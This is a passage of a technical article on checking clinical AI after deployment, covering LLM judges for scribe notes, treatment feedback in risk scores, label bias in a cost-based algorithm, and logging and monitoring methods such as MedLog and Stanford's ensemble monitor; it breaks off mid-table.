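Clinicians can't review AI text as fast as hospitals now produce it. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one vendor's scribe drafts notes for over a million visits a week. Developers and hospitals therefore use a second language model as a judge, which compares the note with the transcript and grades it against written criteria.

To calibrate a judge, several clinicians grade the same notes by the same criteria, without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. They settle disagreements by a method chosen in advance, and the team compares the judge's grades with the agreed grades. The team should also lock the judge's model version and instructions beforehand, since the Fox audit showed how much a change of instruction can matter. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 had no validation by human experts.

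Overall agreement is a poor measure of success. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which clinicians consider 5 of 100 notes unsafe, and the judge passes all 5 and wrongly fails 5 others. The two agree on 90% of the notes, although the judge's sensitivity is zero. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

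The observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.90. Each side fails 5% of the notes, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. Kappa is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If 50 of the 100 notes were unsafe and the judge made the same ten mistakes, agreement would still be 90%, but sensitivity would be 90% and kappa would be 0.8.

Judges are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. In their judge study, Fox and colleagues took accurate notes, removed one fact from some and added or altered a fact in others, and asked eight versions of a judge to score each changed note and its original. A judge that guessed would rank the original higher half the time. The judges ranked it higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed (ties count as half). The team's own commercial judge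 did no better on omissions, at 52%. Omissions are probably harder to detect because the note contains no false sentence for the judge to check.

Telling the judge to look for missing information hardly helped, but having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If a hospital used it on 1,000 notes, 180 of which had an omission, it would flag about 66 of those 180 and about 51 complete notes. About 13% of the notes it accepted (114 of 883) would still have an omission.

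This is why clinicians must also review a random sample of the notes that a judge accepts. If they review only flagged notes, they learn how many warnings are false but not what the judge missed. In the example, a random sample of 100 accepted notes would turn up about 13 omissions. Reviewers shouldn't know which notes the judge accepted, because that could influence their assessments. A hospital can't rely on the published detection rates instead, because Fox and colleagues found that the judges' thresholds did not carry over from the test notes to real scribes' notes.

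The judge, like the scribe, can change over time. To tell which has changed, a hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded and have the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the notes and the clinicians' grades stay the same, a shift in scores larger than the usual variation between runs suggests that the judge has changed. If scores on the fixed set hold steady but scores on new notes fall, the scribe or the mix of patients has probably changed. The fixed set becomes less representative as patients and notes change, so clinicians also have to grade fresh notes. For example, they might find that more notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay level because its criteria never covered those instructions.

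Relying on an AI judge becomes riskier when a team uses its scores to improve the tool. If developers try fifty prompts and keep the one with the highest score, they favour prompts whose errors the judge can't detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who had no part in choosing the new version compare it with the old one, on cases the developers have never used.

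## Why patient outcomes can mislead about a model in use

Hospitals can compare a risk score with what later happens to the patient, which is a clearer test than any they have for an AI scribe's notes. But the comparison is fair only if the score did not affect the outcome. Hospitals use these models to prompt staff to intervene, and a patient treated in time may never have the event the model predicted.

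### Treatment feedback

*Treatment feedback* is the change in outcomes caused by staff acting on a model's prediction. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Under ordinary care, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The hospital first runs the model without showing anyone the alerts. When it starts showing them to staff, treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

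| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUROC, counting only flagged or not flagged | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The model is unchanged and 20 patients have avoided a crisis, but all three accuracy measures are worse. A manager who saw only these measures might switch the model off.

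*On the impact of predictive analytics driven disease management interventions* describes an insurer that offered support to some members because an algorithm rated them as high risk, and to others through its standard process. Over the next year, the high-risk members were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the others to visit an emergency department. An analysis of members who got no support suggested that, without it, the high-risk group would have used more care than the other group. Anyone who compared only predictions with outcomes would have concluded that the algorithm gave higher risk ratings to people at lower risk.

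A poor result can also mean that the model is poor. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that treatment feedback changes how results like the Epic Sepsis Model's at Michigan should be interpreted. But feedback can't plausibly explain most of that result. The model flagged only a third of the recorded sepsis cases. For its true sensitivity to have been 60%, the alerts would have had to prevent two thirds of the sepsis cases it correctly predicted.

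### What retraining would teach the model

The usual advice for a model that has lost accuracy is to retrain it on recent records. In the example above, the retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100 flagged earlier. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the new version won't flag them, staff won't give the extra treatment, and 40 of the next 100 will deteriorate instead of the predicted 20. Retraining on those records would raise the estimate to 40% and bring back the alerts and the extra treatment, so the model would again overestimate the risk.

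*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) calls this kind of update a "naive model replacement". The 20% correctly estimates the risk to a patient whose doctors have seen an alert and responded to it. But a doctor deciding whether to respond needs to know the risk if nobody does. The pneumonia model that learned that asthma is protective had the same flaw, though the treatment in that case was ordinary care rather than a response to an earlier model.

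The problem also affects scores much older than current AI. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE II, a risk score for heart patients. A new version fitted to today's population would estimate the risk that remains after doctors have seen the existing score and possibly acted on it. In principle, developers could correct for this by recording each treatment a score prompted, but the paper describes this as impractical in most UK healthcare settings because they lack the digital infrastructure.

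Keeping old records in the training data somewhat reduces treatment feedback. Guan and colleagues describe a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent data alone. A plausible reason is that the full history includes patients from before the model arrived. Those patients are also the least like today's, so relying on their records increases dataset shift.

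### Several models on the same patients

Hospitals often run several prediction models at once, and each can change the outcomes that the others predict. Suppose one model warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and another predicts death. If the kidney warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the second model's prediction of death will look like a false alarm, even though the patient would have died without the treatment.

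Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of using predictive models at Mount Sinai. Their paper, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, describes such models as victims of their own success. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A mortality model built after a kidney model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models started together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

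The ranges are wide, and any such simulation has to assume how often doctors follow a prediction and how well the treatment works, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The second scenario is the hardest for hospitals to handle, because the new model is faulty from the start and its developer may not know that another model affected the training data.

Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. Without such records, he told Medical Xpress (2023), a carelessly deployed model can spoil current and future ones. A useful record would include who saw each alert and what they did next, which a log of scores alone doesn't contain.

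### Predictions that confirm themselves

Treatment feedback makes a model look worse than it is when staff give more treatment to patients with a bad prognosis. But staff sometimes give these patients less treatment, and a pessimistic prediction can then bring about the outcome it predicted. For example, doctors may reserve scarce ventilators for patients who are likely to survive, and van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer exist partly to spare patients treatment that seems futile.

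Their main example is hypothetical. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and from then on treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With some invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the result looks like this:

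| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the growth-rate model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months and the model's AUROC goes up.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC is at least as high after deployment as before, and *harmful* to a group if that group does worse than under the old treatment policy. For a good outcome $Y=1$, such as survival, and a group of patients with feature $X=x$, a harmful self-fulfilling model satisfies both conditions:

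$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{after}}\ge\text{AUROC}_{\text{before}}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{after}}(Y=1\mid X=x)<P_{\text{before}}(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" proves that if doctors used to treat everyone, now treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps every group, the model's AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk) cannot fall. Withdrawing the treatment harms the patients whom the model already expected to do badly, which widens the gap in outcomes between the groups. The proof holds however accurate the model was on past records, so good validation results don't rule out this harm. In numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models also occurred with treatment effects of ordinary size.

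What a change in AUROC means therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody | Patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |

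The deterioration example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. Few hospitals could use the table directly, because it assumes two groups of patients, a single treatment that either all patients or none previously received, and no other change in the patients. Most treatments are given to some patients but not others before a model is introduced. The table is still a good reason not to treat a stable or rising AUROC as proof of safety.

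Good calibration can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not affected the outcome it predicts. Either doctors did not change treatment, or they changed it only for patients whose outcome does not depend on it. The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. If radiotherapy did nothing for one group's survival, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to that group would stay calibrated and would spare those patients the side effects.

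Accuracy can be a poor guide to benefit even when nobody has acted on the predictions yet. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) demonstrates this with an artificial trial in which each "patient" is a point that wind pushes along a line and has an event after moving one unit. The study compared four alert models and a control group without alerts, with 1,000 patients in each arm, and found that the standard metrics did not show how many events each model would prevent. Timing is one likely reason for this in real hospitals, because an alert minutes before a cardiac arrest is easy to get right but leaves staff little time to prevent the arrest.

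The most direct solution is to measure whether patients do better with the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians or teams and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result. Trials take a long time and test one version of a model, so a hospital still needs a way to check the model between trials.

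### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

To find out whether the model is still accurate, a hospital has to estimate how flagged patients would have done if nobody had acted on the alert. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA compare ways to do this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). Their example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment within five days.

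A hospital can hide the alert for a random share of flagged patients and count how many of them have the event. Because these patients are chosen by chance, they should resemble the other flagged patients. The method assumes that hiding the alert leaves care as it would have been without the model. That assumption can fail if nurses can see the score elsewhere in the record, or if months of alerts have changed how they treat everyone.

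Hiding alerts means that some patients miss out on treatment. In the deterioration example, hiding 20 of the 100 alerts would lead to about 8 events in those 20 patients instead of 4, a result compatible with a true PPV anywhere from 19% to 64%. Estimating the PPV to within 5 percentage points would require hiding nearly 400 alerts and lead to almost 80 events that treatment would have prevented. A hospital could hardly justify that for a model known to work this well. But trials that measure patient outcomes are rare, as Lunde found, so hospitals usually don't know whether an alert helps, and it's then much less clear that patients would be worse off without it.

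*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets* argues for a similar approach to retraining, on the grounds that a safe update needs recent data on patients whose doctors did not use the score. The paper assumes that patients generally benefit from more accurate scores, so those in the hold-out set forgo some benefit to help later patients. Feng and colleagues consider a milder form of randomisation, in which every patient could receive either kind of care but is more likely to receive the recommended kind.

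**Analysing patients whose care did not change.** Staff don't respond to every alert, so a hospital could look only at flagged patients who got no extra treatment. This withholds care from nobody. But the method assumes that untreated patients are like treated ones, which is usually false because staff treat the patients who look worse. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients look ill and have a 60% risk, while the rest look well and have a 20% risk, so the true PPV is still 40%.

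| | Flagged | Left untreated | Untreated patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Look well | 50 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 14 |

Among the untreated patients, 14 of 50 deteriorate, so the hospital would estimate a positive predictive value of 28% and wrongly conclude that the model had become less accurate.

**Weighting by the probability of treatment.** The hospital can correct for this if it knows how likely each kind of patient was to go untreated. Only one in five of the ill-looking patients did, so each of them counts as five people. Four in five of the well-looking patients did, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted number of events is 6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40, which gives the correct PPV of 40%. In general, for $n$ flagged patients,

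$$\widehat{\text{PPV}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\frac{Y_i}{P(A_i=0\mid X_i)}$$

where $A_i=0$ means that patient $i$ went untreated, $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the event, and $X_i$ is what the records contain about the patient.

This method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If a nurse acted because a patient looked grey and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong, and the hospital can't discover this from the data. Every kind of patient must also have a real chance of going untreated. If staff treat 49 of the 50 ill-looking patients, the one untreated patient has to represent all 50, and the estimated PPV is about 60% if that patient deteriorates and about 10% otherwise. Feng and colleagues note that this problem is more likely with an accurate model. The method also requires a preliminary study after deployment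 to learn who gets treated, and nobody monitors the model during that study.

Feng and colleagues propose another check that needs neither weights nor a preliminary study, though it still relies on complete records. It requires a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without follow-up. The hospital compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received, and looks for groups in which the predictions are too extreme. The result is harder to interpret than a PPV, and a small group can trigger an alarm even if the model was never well calibrated for that group.

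In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the relation between patients' data and readmission changed suddenly after 500 patients. The check that ignored treatment feedback gave erratic results. It detected the change fastest when the change affected every patient, partly because treatment had already lowered the PPV, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the checks that corrected for treatment feedback, the one for extreme predictions was consistently the best. Randomising care helped only in some cases, so they considered ordinary records a reasonable choice for the readmission model. However, the simulated records contained everything the method needed, and a real hospital can't be sure that its own records do.

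### Missing and late diagnoses

All of these methods assume that the hospital eventually learns who had the condition. Often it learns this only for patients who get tested, and the alert can affect who gets tested. Statisticians have called this problem *verification bias* since at least the 1980s.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, and software flags 100 patients, 50 of whom have it. Doctors biopsy every flagged patient but only one in ten of the others, so they find the 50 flagged cancers and about 5 of the 50 unflagged ones. The measured sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, although the true figure is 50%. Biopsying a random sample of unflagged patients would correct the estimate, but most of those sampled would have an invasive procedure they didn't need.

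An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues mention that hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient who already has a high predicted risk of readmission. The Deterioration Index could have the same problem, because a transfer to intensive care counts as a correct prediction and an alert might prompt a cautious doctor to order one. Such transfers raise the measured PPV, while successful treatment lowers it. Both effects may occur in the same hospital, so the PPV could stay steady because they cancel out.

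Changes in testing can affect recorded outcomes even when no alert prompts them. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt sepsis models from the published inputs of two commercial products and tested them on later years of records from one hospital database. Intensive care staff had changed how they took microbiology samples, which delayed the recorded onset of sepsis in the last years of the data. A model that still warned at the same point in a patient's illness would have seemed to warn earlier.

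Other labels are reliable but arrive late. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model predicts death within six months, so the hospital can't fully judge a prediction made in January until July. Checking earlier can make the model look worse than it is. If 30 of 100 flagged patients will die within six months at an even rate, only 10 will have died after two months, and the PPV will appear to be 10% instead of 30%. In breast screening, a cancer that the software missed may not be found until the next screening round. By the time such labels arrive, the hospital's treatments, patients or model may have changed.

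### Health costs in place of health needs

A label can also measure the wrong thing even when it is complete and prompt. Writing mostly about self-driving cars, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that operational records can be accurate without measuring what an evaluator wants to know. The best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

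The algorithm helped select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. According to slides from a 2023 talk, SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, it reached 70 million patients a year, and all such software reached 150 to 200 million. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

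The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. The developer had left out race. The score predicted cost about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

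An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

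To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also checked whether the programme had distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

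Next they trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
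| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, and the models performed fairly similarly by the usual measures. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

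Routine monitoring would have missed the problem too. The algorithm had no drift to detect, and a hospital that checked its calibration separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong if it used cost as the outcome. Finding the bias required a measure of health other than the developer's label. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses. That would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the real gap may be larger. The study also relies on the programme's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which may not be true.

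The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training method but trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Afterwards, the researchers offered other developers free help to remove bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. They also began working unpaid with the manufacturer to build better labels into a later version. The 84% figure comes from an experiment and isn't evidence that any patient's score changed. Most US hospitals still use AI to pick out high-risk outpatients. A hospital with its own lab results can repeat the central check without the vendor's help by comparing how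 ill patients from different groups are at the same score.

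## How a fault in a running system is detected

Patient outcomes arrive late, and they can be misleading when the model's output has influenced treatment, so a hospital that relies on them alone may run a faulty system for months. It can look for earlier signs in the software's logs, the model's inputs and its scores. Clinicians can also check a sample of cases by hand. The easier checks are faster, but they give less information about whether the model is right.

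Only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan in a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some developers may have had unpublished plans, and the share may have risen since. Hospitals often can't monitor these tools themselves. According to Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, most customers of commercial AI have no independent way to measure its performance and have to rely on the vendor.

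### Software logs

A log records when the software ran, its version, the data it received and its output. Staff can learn from it that a data feed has stopped or that the vendor has installed a new version, but not that a model is giving wrong answers while running normally.

Hospitals have no common way to log the use of AI models. EHR audit logs record who opened which part of a patient's record, but not when an AI model was used. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format, MedLog, modelled on syslog, which computer systems use to record events. Each run of a model creates a record with nine fields.

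| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, event number and version of the format |
| Model | Name and version |
| User | The person or program that ran the model |
| Target | The patient or insurance claim concerned |
| Inputs | The data or prompt |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as documents the model retrieved |
| Outputs | The score, text or advice for staff or patients |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient |
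| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The software can add outcomes and feedback later, and a clinic with little equipment can start with the header, model and outputs. Hospitals need a record of staff responses to detect treatment feedback, and the outcomes field could hold it.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. At the University Hospital of Bern, it recorded 223,840 predictions for 212 intensive care patients by BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors had noticed many alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate in patients who later deteriorated and in those who didn't. The hospital stopped sending alerts to doctors during that hour.

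The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. BEACON uses lactate results, and its risk estimates fell as the last result got older. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours, the average estimate was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the falling estimate as a sign of recovery. BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before release and found only a small one, but they had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when the problem is worst.

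Logging a single model that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million records in eight months at Mount Sinai in New York, and the records contain private information about patients and staff. Hospitals can reduce both the volume of records and the privacy risk by storing pointers to the patient record instead of copies, and by keeping full detail only for a sample of cases or after an update.

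### Input monitoring

Input monitoring compares the data a model receives now with data from a reference period, such as the months when the hospital validated the model. It does not require diagnoses, so it can run every day. It can catch a laboratory's change of units, a field that has gone blank after an EHR update, or an influx of older patients.

The simplest monitoring software examines one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose a faulty interface swaps blood pressures between patients. The overall distributions of blood pressure and heart rate stay the same, but a patient in shock may now appear to have a normal pressure. Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares whole records, can detect such a change, but Dolin and colleagues point out that comparisons across many inputs need more patients.

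Even a perfect comparison of input distributions can't reveal concept drift, and it misses isolated bad records. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from "hard failures", in which a single extreme test result or unreadable image leads to a confident wrong prediction. One such record among thousands barely changes the distribution, so the software has to check each record for implausible values before the model uses it.

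Input monitoring also raises alarms about harmless changes. It could have done so at Clalit, where the results of one blood test shifted but the predictions hardly changed.

### Output monitoring

A hospital can also track the model's scores, the number of alerts per day and the share of patients flagged. Tracking these would within days have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It can also catch an unannounced model update that changes the scores.

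A model's outputs can change without a fault, since a good influenza model should flag more people in January. In the MedLog pilot at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model for detecting severe tetanus had at least 90% confidence in 39.8% of its night-time alerts and 14.6% of its daytime ones. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and treatment disturb the pulse signal during the day. It isn't possible to tell from the outputs alone whether the model was overconfident at night or underconfident during the day.

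Some serious faults leave the outputs looking normal. If the software attached every score to the next patient on the list, the hospital would see the usual scores and the usual number of alerts, but for the wrong patients.

With a language model, a hospital can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. At the University of California San Diego, a model extracts data for sepsis quality reports. Its answers matched 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Answers that differ are worth checking by hand, but this method can miss errors because a model may repeat the same mistake every time.

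### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

A second opinion on each output is more informative than a count of alerts. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford to provide second opinions on software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. The system, called the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans to do the same task. For each new scan, it counts how many of the five agree with the software. It requires neither the software's weights nor a diagnosis, so it works with commercial software whose internal workings are hidden.

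The number of networks that agree with the device determines how much confidence a radiologist should have in its result. If the device reports a bleed, confidence rises when all five networks agree and falls when two or fewer do. If the device reports no bleed, confidence falls only when all five disagree. The radiologist then reviews the low-confidence scans without relying on the device.

The team tested EMM with an FDA-cleared device on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed.

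| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

EMM fully agreed with the device in 138 of the 592 scans the device got wrong, almost a quarter. Fang and colleagues emphasise that these shared errors made up only about 4% of all scans. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeds. Full agreement would have made a radiologist more confident in these wrong answers. Nobody outside the vendor knows whether it trained the device on the same public scans as EMM, which would make shared errors more likely.

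The test set had far more bleeds than most clinics see, so the researchers recalculated the results for lower rates. For 1,000 scans of which 5% show a bleed, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Device's answer | Scans | Device's errors | Errors EMM flags | Correct answers EMM flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 65 | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed | 935 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

EMM is clearly useful when the device reports a bleed. When it reports none, Fang and colleagues conclude that the false alarms outweigh the gain in accuracy at this rate. That conclusion depends on weighting an unnecessary second look about the same as a missed bleed, but many radiologists would accept looking again at 18 scans to find four bleeds. The larger problem is that EMM doesn't flag 16 missed bleeds. The calculation also assumes that radiologists correct every error they review.

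*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race. Each new task also requires its own labelled scans to train the five networks. The 2025 paper suggests tracking the rate of agreement over time to detect drift, but it didn't test this. The five networks can also lose accuracy when scanners or patients change, so a fall in agreement could mean that either the device or its monitor had got worse.

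### Samples checked by clinicians

A hospital can't find out whether outputs are correct unless someone labels cases. Clinicians can review a random sample each month and record the right answer without seeing the model's answer. This can catch concept drift, scores attached to the wrong patients and many other faults that leave inputs and outputs looking normal. The sample has to include cases that raised no warning, as it does when clinicians review AI scribes' notes.

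Small samples miss rare errors, and careful review takes time that clinicians don't have. Radiology departments can save some of that time by checking the AI's output against the radiologist's report. But if the radiologist saw the AI's output first, automation bias may have led them to repeat its mistake in the report.

Language models can extract diagnoses from radiology reports, which would let a hospital check far more scans. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, by Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automatic monitor of a commercial brain-bleed detector, using 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. A language model used as a monitor needs to be calibrated against clinicians, as do the models that grade AI scribes' notes.

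### Full outcomes

Once a hospital knows what happened to every patient, it can calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, both overall and for each group. It should measure calibration even if the model still ranks patients well. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which ranking stayed stable while the predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates.

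A hospital that knows the outcome of every prediction can find failures that affect too few predictions to noticeably change an average. Mount Sinai's model for predicting missed appointments, made by Epic, had an AUROC of 0.646 over eight months. It predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of all predictions, and many were for women's health, which is much rarer at other times of day. The AUROC also fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather.

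A hospital knows the same day whether a patient missed an appointment, but most medical outcomes take longer to learn. Treatment given in response to a prediction can also change the outcome, and the outcome may be recorded inaccurately, so even complete records leave some questions about a model unanswered.

### Testing for change and testing for harm

Any of these measurements will vary by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a difference is real. Dolin and colleagues recommend two separate hypothesis tests. A data test asks whether the distribution of the data, $P$, has changed since a reference period:

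$$H_0: P_{\text{before}}=P_{\text{now}}\qquad H_1: P_{\text{before}}\ne P_{\text{now}}$$

A performance test asks whether a measure $M$, such as sensitivity, has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_{\text{before}}-M_{\text{now}}\le\tau\qquad H_1: M_{\text{before}}-M_{\text{now}}>\tau$$

In both cases the hospital assumes $H_0$ until the evidence against it is strong. Setting the tolerance is a clinical decision about how much worse the model can get before someone must act. A hospital can also test $M_{\text{now}}$ against a fixed minimum, which is simpler when there is no good baseline.

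The data test often raises an alarm when the performance test doesn't. The model may give little weight to the input that changed, or the new patients may be ones it handles well. With enough data, the test also detects changes too small to matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for a single input, looks at the share of patients below each possible value and finds where the two periods differ most. At the 5% level, it signals a change if that gap exceeds

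$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1}{n_0\,n_1}}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With 1,000 patients in each, the gap has to exceed 6.1 percentage points. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough.

Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same, if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes (concept drift). A hospital that tested performance only after an alarm about inputs would miss this. Dolin and colleagues therefore also test inputs and outcomes together, which requires labels.

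An average can also hide a fault. If a model becomes better for young patients and worse for old ones, its overall accuracy may stay at 90%. Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong, then testing whether the errors now affect different kinds of patients than before.

When few patients have the condition a model is meant to detect, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works well. Suppose the model's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 70%, and the hospital has 20 patients with the condition. A statistical test at the 5% level has only a 23% chance of detecting the drop.

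### How long detection takes

The number of patients needed to detect this drop reliably follows from a standard formula. Assume the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 80%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 70%. The number of patients with the condition is then

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 109$$

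If 7% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs to see about 1,560 patients to find 109 who have it. How long that takes depends on how many patients it sees each month.

| | Patients per month | With the condition | Time to reach 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
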